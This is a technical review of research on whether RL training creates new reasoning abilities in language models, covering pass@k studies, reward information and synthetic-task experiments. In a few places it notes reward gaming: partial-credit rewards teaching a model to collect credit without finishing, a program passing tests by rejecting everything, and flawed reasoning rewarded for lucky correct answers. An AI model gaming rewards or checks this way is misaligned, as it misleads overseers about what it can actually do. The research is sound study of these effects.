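Training on one problem can help with another because the same weights produce both answers. A model that learns to carry digits reliably in short sums will probably also carry them more reliably in long ones. The probability of a correct long sum can therefore rise before the model has ever sampled one. Over thousands of updates, the model begins to solve sums that were too hard at the start and to receive rewards for them.

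Rewards for partial progress, known as dense rewards, can have a similar effect. In the earlier ten-step task, the model gets each step right 10% of the time, so its chance of getting all ten right in one rollout is one in ten billion. If getting the first step right earns its own reward, about 81% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain at least one success. Once the model takes that step reliably, it has the same chance of finding the second, and so on up to the tenth, so it never has to find all ten at once.

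This requires someone to know which intermediate steps deserve a reward, and rewarding the wrong steps may teach the model to collect partial credit without finishing the problem. Li and Liu would not attribute such a gain to RL alone, but that is partly a disagreement about what counts as RL. Easier problems can serve the same purpose without any change to the reward, if their solutions form parts of the solutions to the harder ones.

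### Making single steps more reliable

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that RL can create the ability to solve long problems just by making a model better at steps it can already take. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of a complete solution is the product of their success rates, so it falls steeply as steps are added. The paper calls this decline the multiplicative barrier. In its example, raising the success rate of each step from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the chance of solving a five-step problem from 0.24% to 16.8%.

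The effect grows with length. The table below shows what happens when training raises the success rate per step from 60% to 95%.

| Steps in the task | Success per attempt before RL | At least one success in 1,000 attempts before RL | Success per attempt after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 5 | 7.8% | Over 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 99.8% | 60% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 3.6% | 36% |
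| 30 | 0.00002% | 0.02% | 21% |

The base model could already solve the ten-step task within a budget of 1,000 attempts, so RL only elicited that ability. On the 30-step task, the base model succeeds about 2 times in 10 million, so it would need 4.5 million attempts on average to find one solution. That is nearly as many rollouts as R1-Zero's whole training run. By the definition of accessible support, RL created the ability to solve the 30-step task, though none of the individual steps was new.

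This is consistent with the exponential tilt. With β at 0.1, applying the tilt directly to the 30-step task would raise the success rate to only about 0.5%. But raising the success rate on a single step from 60% to 95% multiplies the odds of success by just under 13, a small change compared with the earlier examples. Thirty such improvements make the complete solution nearly a million times more likely. The training signal is also plentiful, because at a 60% success rate almost every group of 16 attempts at a single step contains both successes and failures.

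Wang and colleagues tested the idea with four artificial systems of algebra that were unlikely to appear in pre-training text. One works like a simplified cipher machine with three letters, each standing for a number from 0 to 25. Combining "A, C, Z" with "B, B, C" means adding the numbers in each position and starting again from 0 after 25, which gives "B, D, B". The team trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with GRPO for 100 steps, using 12,800 problems with one operation each. They then tested the models on 800 problems with two to five operations.

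Before training, the models failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had success rates of at least 12.5%, with an average of about 60% among that group. The success rate on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. This is good evidence that training on single operations can make longer calculations practical without any reward for them.

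It is less clearly evidence of creation, because 128 is a small number of attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A five-step problem with a 0.24% success rate, Wang and colleagues' own example, would probably yield no success in 128 attempts but would have about a 91% chance of yielding at least one in 1,000. Problems with 20 or 30 operations would have been a stronger test.

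The steps may also not be independent. The product will underestimate a model that notices and corrects a mistake, and may overestimate one whose early mistake confuses everything after it. The argument also assumes that the model can already combine steps, because otherwise making each one more reliable will not help much.

Training also made some single operations less reliable, especially in the Llama and Gemma models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards average performance over all problems without preventing losses on any one of them. Success rates multiply across steps, and this multiplication, which makes long solutions possible, can also make them fail. A skill that falls from 95% to 80% looks only slightly worse on a one-step task, but over 30 steps its success rate falls from 21% to about 0.1%.

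None of this shows how broad the new ability is. In the experiment, the longer problems used the same operations as the training problems, so the models may have learned only four skills that now work over longer calculations. The gain would be general only if the models improved at steps that many kinds of task share, such as copying an intermediate result correctly or checking it before continuing.

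### How much information a reward carries

If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail reward carries on average

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit of information when both answers are equally likely, so the maximum is one bit per rollout, at a 50% success rate. At 5%, a rare success carries 4.3 bits, but the far more common failure carries only 0.07, so the average is about 0.29. At 0.5%, the average is about 0.05.

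The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pre-training in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that pre-training provides about 3 bits per token for most of its length. A reasoning task with a 10,000-token rollout provides at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent task that takes a million tokens provides a hundred times less per token. Ord concludes that the shift to RL has cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

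In *bits per sample*, Patel splits RL's efficiency into two factors, samples per unit of computation and bits per sample. Long rollouts reduce the samples per unit of computation. Success rates near zero reduce the bits per sample, which he argues also makes RL much less efficient for most of training.

Pass/fail rewards provide little information in total. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts could have supplied at most one bit each, or about 660 kilobytes altogether. At 3 bits per token, pre-training offers that much in fewer than two million tokens. GRPO also wastes some of the information, because the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with no successes. At a 5% success rate, 44% of groups of 16 have none.

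These are upper limits on what a pass/fail reward can convey, and some training provides more information. Partial credit can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. In agent tasks, the model also receives error messages and other responses from its environment, which contain information it did not generate. Reinforcing the actions it takes in response can carry some of that information into the weights.

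The AI company Thinking Machines reached a similar conclusion by asking how much of a model RL needs to change. Its *LoRA Without Regret* tested LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It reports that in RL, even very small additions worked as well as training all the weights. The researchers had expected this because RL supplies so little information. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) repeats a rough calculation by John Schulman, who led the development of PPO. With 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each, the rewards supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest possible LoRA addition to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million parameters, which is more than enough to hold that information.

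### Whether few bits mean narrow learning

Ord suspects RL teaches less broadly than pre-training because it supplies so little information. Pre-training covered thousands of subjects developers had not singled out, so a model that improved on one test usually improved on others too. He contrasts this with the agents DeepMind trained with RL. Learning one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another, and an agent with superhuman skill at Go could not play noughts and crosses. He therefore expects further RL to produce strong results on the tasks developers choose and fewer unexpected abilities outside them.

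Ord presents this as a hypothesis, and it also depends on the assumption that broad abilities take more information to teach than narrow ones, which is not always true. The keyboard shortcuts of a spreadsheet program take many bits to specify and help with only that program, while "Check the result before you submit it" is a short instruction that helps almost everywhere. Twenty bits are enough to pick one option out of a million, so if a pre-trained model already has a general method of checking but seldom uses it, a small amount of reward could get the model to use it more often.

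The game-playing agents are a poor guide here because they had no broad pre-training, so they had no general method for RL to select. The experiment with RL on a single maths problem is closer to the case of language models, although the benchmarks where scores improved also tested maths.

A small change also leaves little room for memorising answers. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) uses this to seek mathematical guarantees that what a model learns from RLVR will carry over to new problems. It first trains a "teacher" model with no limit on the size of the change, then trains a second model to imitate the teacher through a change that fits into a few kilobytes. A change that small cannot store the answers to many thousands of problems, so high scores on them must come largely from something reusable. But such guarantees normally apply to new problems from the same source as the training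 problems, so they would hold equally whether the model had learned a narrow skill or general reasoning.

The information argument is stronger as a limit on how much new content RL can add. Rewards carrying 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) of information could not teach a model the vocabulary and grammar of an unknown language, but they might well make steps it already knows reliable enough that it can complete a 30-step solution. This change would be close to elicitation under the excess description length that Donoway and colleagues propose, because training added little information. But it is creation when measured by accessible support, because the base model could not have produced the solution in any ordinary number of attempts.

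## Comparing models over many attempts at each problem

One way to test whether RL creates new abilities is to have the base model and the trained model each attempt the same problems hundreds of times. If RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows. If RL creates new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead on problems that the base model keeps failing. Researchers usually plot the results as pass@k against *k*.

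### The comparison by Yue and colleagues

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with the models they started from in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, the team tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME. They sampled answers of up to 16,384 tokens at a temperature of 0.6, with up to 128 attempts per problem on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the small competition sets.

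The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. Results for code and images followed the same pattern. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the largest base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 percentage points at *k* = 128.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and held back 821 similar ones for testing.

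| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 67.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 64.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, pass@1 on new problems more than doubled, while pass@256 fell by less than a point, or about seven problems. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. With Reinforce++, an alternative to GRPO, pass@256 on the new problems was 69.7%, slightly above the base model's. The evidence that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve is therefore stronger for long training runs than for short ones.

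The RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

The team also measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers. On two AIME problems, the average probability per token was about the same as for the base model's own more typical answers. This is weaker evidence, because it covers only two problems and a per-token average does not show how often a model would produce a complete correct solution.

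Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL methods of the time made correct answers more frequent but added no reasoning abilities beyond those of the base model. They contrasted this with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested, so the test can detect new abilities.

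### How the curves cross

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time. After RL, it solves each of 60 problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. The base model's pass@k is 1 − 0.98^*k*, and the RL model's is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^*k*).

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 32 | 48% | 60% |
| 46 | 61% | 60% |
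| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The curves meet near *k* = 46. On a single attempt, the RL model is 27 times as likely as the base model to be right, but it no longer solves 40 problems that the base model could solve within a few hundred attempts.

Suppose that the base model could never solve ten of the 60 problems that the RL model solves, and solved each of the other 90 problems in the set 2% of the time. RL would have created the ability to solve those ten, yet the curves would still cross near *k* = 55, and the base model would lead by 89% to 60% at *k* = 256. If the base model leads at large *k*, RL lost more problems than it gained, but it may still have gained some.

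### Why RL loses problems

When a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of eight rollouts has only a 15% chance of containing a success. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that the losses occur on problems like this, which the base model rarely solves. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, training can settle on a wrong approach before a right one is sampled.

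In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's answers lose diversity because it keeps training on problems it can already solve. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, so its pass@256 is already practically 100%. Further training on it cannot raise that figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth and the last pass, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

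During training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues updated the model only on problems with no success in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would get no training signal from these problems, because it compares rewards within a group and every attempt in the group has the same reward. Chen, Zheng and colleagues instead give each failure a reward of −1 without that comparison, which can still make the sampled wrong answers less probable. Some of the decline that Yue and colleagues measured may therefore come from how standard RLVR distributes its updates across problems.

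### Studies in which the trained model stayed ahead

The best-known contrary result is *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning. The team trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for thousands of steps, including on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning task. On many tasks, the trained model reached a pass rate of 100%, while the base model produced no correct solution however often it was sampled. The team suspected that earlier studies had trained on a single domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

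Training length alone does not explain the difference, because in Yue and colleagues' run pass@256 kept falling as training went on. The choice of tasks probably matters more. Their base model already solved 96.2% of the MATH500 benchmark within 256 attempts, so RL could have added at most 19 of the 500 problems, whereas unfamiliar puzzles leave far more room for improvement.

Practice on easier puzzles may have helped the model learn to solve harder ones on which the base model's success rate was zero, as with the short and long sums. This would fit the ProRL result, but the pass@k curves cannot confirm it.

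Larger groups also help with rare successes. *BroRL* (2025) started from a later ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. With 16 rollouts per prompt, the model stagnated and then got worse under further training, but it improved again when trained with 512. If a model solves a problem 0.5% of the time, a group of 512 rollouts has a 92% chance of containing a success, compared with 8% for a group of 16.

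In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models on problems near the limit of what each could solve. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. For each model, they then chose ten problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these problems, then ran GRPO on problems from a selected range of difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

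Curriculum training raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. With curriculum training, Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7% to 45.6%. Across the five models, Cai and colleagues count 538 cases in which a base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. After curriculum training, the models could solve the problem in 226 of those cases.

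The models also learned from a teacher's solutions, so the gain does not come from RL alone. The main comparison cannot separate the two effects because it includes no model that was given those solutions without the later RL. Some of the problem counts also don't match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the paper reports 86.

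Agents that act over many turns are a different kind of exception. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO on tasks such as writing code, querying databases and crossing a grid. They found that the RL-trained models stayed ahead as *k* grew. When each attempt allowed few turns, the lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

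Zhu and colleagues suggest that RL made the models better at combining plausible actions into long sequences. The base model assigned the RL-trained model's individual actions nearly as much probability as its own, but it assigned whole successful sequences far less probability than the RL-trained model did. This fits the argument that small gains in reliability per step can make a long task achievable.

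Results also differ by subject, as Cheng and colleagues (2025) found. *INFUSER* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B-Base by self-evolution, reports that the trained model led its base model up to *k* = 128 on four mathematics benchmarks, but that the curves crossed at *k* = 4 on a general reasoning benchmark. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the RL model's lead narrowed as *k* approached 256, as one would expect if RL had made stored facts easier to recall without adding new ones.

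### Lucky guesses and sound reasoning

Many mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a wrong argument that ends in the right number counts as a success. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) describe a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Their starting model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts at each problem, but guessing at random among the 30 values would reach about 99% with only 128.

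AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 0.1% of problems on the first attempt but 64% within 1,024 attempts. A language model does not guess evenly over all thousand numbers, so these figures only show how large the effect of guessing could be.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out guessing by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they examined 25 problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time and found at least one valid solution for 24. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that were easy to guess, then found valid solutions for five of six, leaving out one ambiguous case. They saw the same crossing in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing therefore cannot explain the whole pattern, though it may exaggerate the base models' lead in mathematics.

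Wen and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B, and had a smaller language model judge each chain several times. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up. Under the stricter count, the RL-trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every *k* up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

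They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. If sound arguments reach the right answer 90% of the time and faulty ones 20% of the time, sound arguments receive an above-average reward, and GRPO makes them more probable. But faulty arguments that happen to reach the right answer still receive a full reward, so the model still produces some of them after training.

The stricter measure depends on a judge to catch errors in the reasoning, but Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, found that judges missed them. The researchers took 720 solutions with correct answers and changed one number in the middle of each. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. When the researchers changed only the final answer, the judge still accepted 71%. Two larger judges rejected wrong answers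 more often but also missed the altered steps.

The audit means that CoT-Pass@K cannot establish that the RL-trained model reasoned soundly where the base model guessed. The AIME lead may still be real, since a judge that misses one changed number might still detect a missing argument. The measure also makes little difference for newer models. With 64 attempts, it lowered the scores of newer Qwen and Gemma models by an average of only 4.1 points, compared with 19.7 for older Qwen models.

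Dragoi and colleagues require reliability instead of using a judge. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. On mathematics problems that differed from the training set, GRPO raised the share solved at least 20% of the time from 14.9% to 22.7%, and the share solved at least 80% of the time from 1.1% to 12.0%. Cover@τ filters out most lucky guesses, but it is a poor test of whether RL creates new abilities. If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 10% to 90%, Cover@0.2 counts the problem as newly solved, even though the base model could already solve it sometimes.

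Other papers limit the number of attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at *k* = 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. In the invented example, that limit would hide the crossing, and the RL model would still lead, 60% to 48%.

### Temperature and token limits

RL usually makes a model's answers less varied, so a temperature that suits the base model may be too low for the trained one. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, which on AMC23 meant going from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so temperature accounts for only part of the gap.

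The token limit can matter much more, because an attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer counts as a failure. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models on AIME 2026 with a limit of 16,384 tokens and then with 65,536. Pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%. The lower limit had cut off 84–90% of the attempts.

This probably affected Yue and colleagues' mathematics results less, since the two correct base-model solutions they print are each only about 1,000 tokens long. It is a greater concern for Cai and colleagues' results. One of their starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, scored only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, even though it is the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge. A short token limit could produce such a low score. In that case, training could raise pass@256 partly by teaching the model to finish sooner.

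### What the curves leave open

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to 1.2% on it, or up to 0.3% after 1,024 failures. With more attempts, the base model might therefore have solved some of the problems that curriculum training made solvable. When the base model solves a problem by valid reasoning within the allowed number of attempts, the evidence that training elicited an existing ability is much stronger for that problem.

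Neither result shows what RL taught the model. Learning a technique for one type of equation would produce the same pass@k curve as learning a general habit of checking answers, if both let the model solve the same problems. The curves also cannot show whether the model can learn from experience, because it starts each attempt with no information from earlier ones.

Zhu and colleagues had to compare the models at the same points within a task to find out what had improved in their agents. In programming, the RL-trained model chose the better next action at only 46.8% of these points. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action 67.3% of the time and completed 38.5% of the tasks, against 22.9% for the base model. This ability to recover could be limited to the tasks in the study or carry over to other kinds of task. Only tests on kinds of task left out of training can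 show which.

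## Experiments where the starting knowledge is controlled

A model that solves a new type of problem after RL may have already read hundreds of worked solutions during pre-training. Outsiders rarely know what the training text contained, and even a developer cannot search trillions of tokens for every way of explaining a method. Sampling the base model many times can reveal that knowledge, but only if it shows up within the allowed number of attempts.

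Some researchers therefore control a model's starting knowledge. They invent tasks that pre-training text is very unlikely to contain, train small models from scratch on text they generated, or change how often a model produces a particular behaviour before RL begins. These experiments give clearer evidence about cause and effect than ordinary benchmarks, but their tasks are artificial and their models are small.

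### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that alter a string of characters, for example by reversing it or removing its vowels. They gave the functions uninformative names such as func_16. In the first stage, they showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the code of one function at a time and had it work out the function's output for short strings. They then deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of its correct solutions, so that it had to remember what each function did from the name alone.

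In the second stage, the model was given only the functions' names and was rewarded for predicting the right output. Some problems nested one function inside another. For example, func_16 deletes any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts the marks « and » around every character. Given func_15(func_16("tiheass")), the model has to apply the inner function first to get "tiheas", then the outer one to get «t»«i»«h»«e»«a»«s». In the opposite order, the answer would have seven marked letters, because the marks would separate the two s's before func_16 could delete one. A model that has learned both functions but overlooks the nesting might answer "tiheas".

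The team split the functions into two groups for this stage, one for the training problems and one for the tests. The model therefore knew every function in the tests but had not practised any of them during RL.

RL on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90%, but accuracy on nested pairs stayed below 25%. A model that could combine the functions reliably would be expected to reach 81%. RL on pairs brought accuracy on new pairs to 64%. It also helped with deeper nesting that the model had never practised, raising accuracy from 5% to around 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four.

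The ability to combine functions still weakened as the number of functions grew. If each step succeeded independently, 64% accuracy on pairs would imply 80% per function, and therefore 51% on three functions and 41% on four. The actual figures are much lower. This may be partly because several of the functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder.

Yuan and colleagues also had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems by type of error. Without RL on pairs, more than 50% of answers ignored the nesting and more than 35% misread it. After RL on pairs, no answers ignored the nesting, and the most common error was getting a single function wrong (55%). So the model's approach to the problems changed along with its score.

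The starting model already solved 5% of the three-function problems, so on many of them RL may only have made occasional successes more frequent. Problems with deeper nesting give better evidence of a new ability. On problems with five functions, the RL-trained model led its starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as it did on the ordinary benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used.

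### Shortcuts built from single steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* objects to this experiment because Llama may have already learned to combine operations from its large, unknown pre-training corpus, and RL may only have amplified the habit. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language, and they could check every step it wrote.

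The language has 20 letters, each of which can expand into one to three fixed strings. In one version, *a* can expand to *qs*, *s* to *iq* and *q* to *nd*. The pre-training text consisted of long chains in which each step either expanded one letter or contracted one string back into a letter.

In the RL phase, the model had to shrink a string to a single letter. To reduce *ndiq*, for example, it could replace *nd* with *q* to get *qiq*, then *iq* with *s* to get *qs*, and finally *qs* with *a*. The model earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended in the right letter, even if the steps in between broke the rules. It was limited to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

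A model can save space with a macro, which performs several successive contractions in one step, such as *qiq* to *a*. It can also perform independent contractions in parallel, such as *ndiq* to *qs*. The pre-training text contained neither kind of shortcut.

Before RL, the model solved few of the 80 test problems, which the researchers had divided equally among five levels of difficulty.

| Difficulty | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
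|---|---|---|
| 1 (fits within the token limit) | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| All levels | 11.25% | 17.5% |

Before RL, the model tried 32 problems from the two hardest levels 1,024 times each and failed every time. Over almost 33,000 attempts, that means its average success rate on those levels was probably below 0.01%. After RL on only the first three levels, it solved problems on both of the hardest levels within 16 attempts. Under a budget of 1,024 attempts, this is one of the clearest cases of RL creating a skill.

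Early in training, the model's successes mostly used one rule at a time. Macros became more common from about step 5,000 and overtook single contractions by about step 12,500, while parallel contractions spread later. The model found new macros fastest around step 10,000. By the end, it mostly reused macros it had found earlier, so it had built up a stock of methods rather than relying on a new lucky shortcut each time.

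With a higher token limit, the starting model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time, because they follow the same rules as the easy ones. But the limit was not the only obstacle, since the model failed all 1,024 attempts at more than a third of the first-level problems, even though their solutions fit within the limit.

Length was a greater obstacle in the team's second experiment, which used Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained model. The task was to simplify logic circuits by removing their gates. The researchers replaced the gates' names with meaningless tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time. Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within the length limit, but it rarely solved a circuit with a longer solution, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, it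 solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at the four harder levels, with 16 attempts per circuit. All of these solutions contained at least one valid macro.

### Why rejection fine-tuning fell behind

Both studies compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own successful attempts. When Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on the same nested pairs, it reached only 15% accuracy on new pairs with rejection fine-tuning, compared with 64% with RL. With three functions, accuracy never rose above 2.6% with rejection fine-tuning, compared with 27% with RL. With the artificial language, rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, and RL overtook it.

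The artificial language made it possible to see why. A solution can contain a step that breaks the rules and still end in the right letter. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the whole solution, including the faulty step. The fine-tuned model tried many shortcuts, but many were invalid. With RL, invalid steps stayed rare and a growing share of the shortcuts were valid.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* explains the difference with a short calculation. Suppose *n* of the *G* attempts in a group succeed, and a certain step appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. Adding up the GRPO advantages of all attempts that contain the step gives

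√(*n*(*G* − *n*)) × (*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)).

The result is positive if the step is more common among successes than among failures. The researchers used groups of four attempts. If two succeed, and a faulty step appears in one success and both failures, the result is 2 × (1/2 − 1) = −1, so GRPO makes the step less probable. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the successes, so it makes the same step more probable.

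The calculation leaves out the KL penalty and the limits on each update, so it predicts only the direction of the change. It also doesn't mean that rejection fine-tuning always fails. With very many samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. They diverge when a model trains repeatedly on small samples that contain faulty steps.

### What the model needs from earlier training

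The same researchers varied the small model's pre-training text to find out what RL depended on. When contractions rarely followed one another in that text, RL never reliably led to shortcuts. RL also led to few shortcuts when they kept the total share of contractions at a level that had worked but scattered them, so that long runs were less common. The model needed to have seen examples of reducing a string over several steps in a row, but not the shortcuts themselves.

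Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, varied both the pre-training and the RL. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems, set in zoos or schools and requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which removes most of the lucky guesses that affect ordinary mathematics benchmarks.

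On problems with 2–10 operations, all four kinds of RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. The models could already solve nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts. On harder problems, RL raised pass@128 if the training problems had 11–14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve. This training helped even on problems with 15–20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or much too hard did not bring the same benefit.

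This could explain much of the disagreement between the pass@k studies, because the benchmarks Yue and colleagues used left less room for improvement than the unfamiliar puzzles in *ProRL*. For large models, this is still partly conjecture, because nobody can measure their pre-training coverage in the same way.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as a zoo, and added varying amounts of two-operation problems in a second setting. They then ran RL on problems of up to 20 operations, split equally between the two settings. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, RL failed there. When it made up at least 1%, pass@128 rose by up to 60%, and the models learned to solve even the longest problems in that setting, though the pre-training examples from it had only two operations.

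The team also tested mid-training, a phase between pre-training and RL that continues ordinary next-token training on a narrower selection of text. The mid-training text and the RL problems both covered 11–14 operations, and the team split a fixed amount of computation between the two phases. On new problems of that length, spending 80% of the computation on mid-training and 20% on RL gave the best pass@1. On problems with 15–20 operations, spending most of it on RL worked better, and mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8%.

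Next-token training did well here but badly on the nested string functions, probably because the solutions came from different sources. Mid-training here used correct solutions from the researchers' problem generator, while rejection fine-tuning on the string functions was limited to solutions the model could write itself. Rejection fine-tuning is therefore the fairer comparison with RL.

### Getting from no successes to the first one

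*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) showed that partial credit can give GRPO a signal on problems that the model never solves. The experiment used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player designs a factory that inspects robots carrying strips of coloured tape and accepts or rejects each one. The researchers invented a small programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so a model could not have seen the solutions in pre-training.

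In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept robots whose tape contains a certain sequence of colours, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. RL made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. When the reward was instead the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. One weakness of this partial credit is that a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is the right answer.

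Combining the two rewards worked. After a warm-up with partial credit, the team switched to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model ended up solving nearly 100% of the test puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this jump grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long period of little apparent progress.

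A rough calculation helps explain the plateau. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01%, a fully correct program would turn up about once in 13 steps. GRPO responds strongly to such a rare success, but it may take many of them before the model regularly produces correct programs. Once it does, nearly every step contains useful examples and progress speeds up. Someone who stopped the run after 300 steps would have wrongly concluded that RL could not teach the task.

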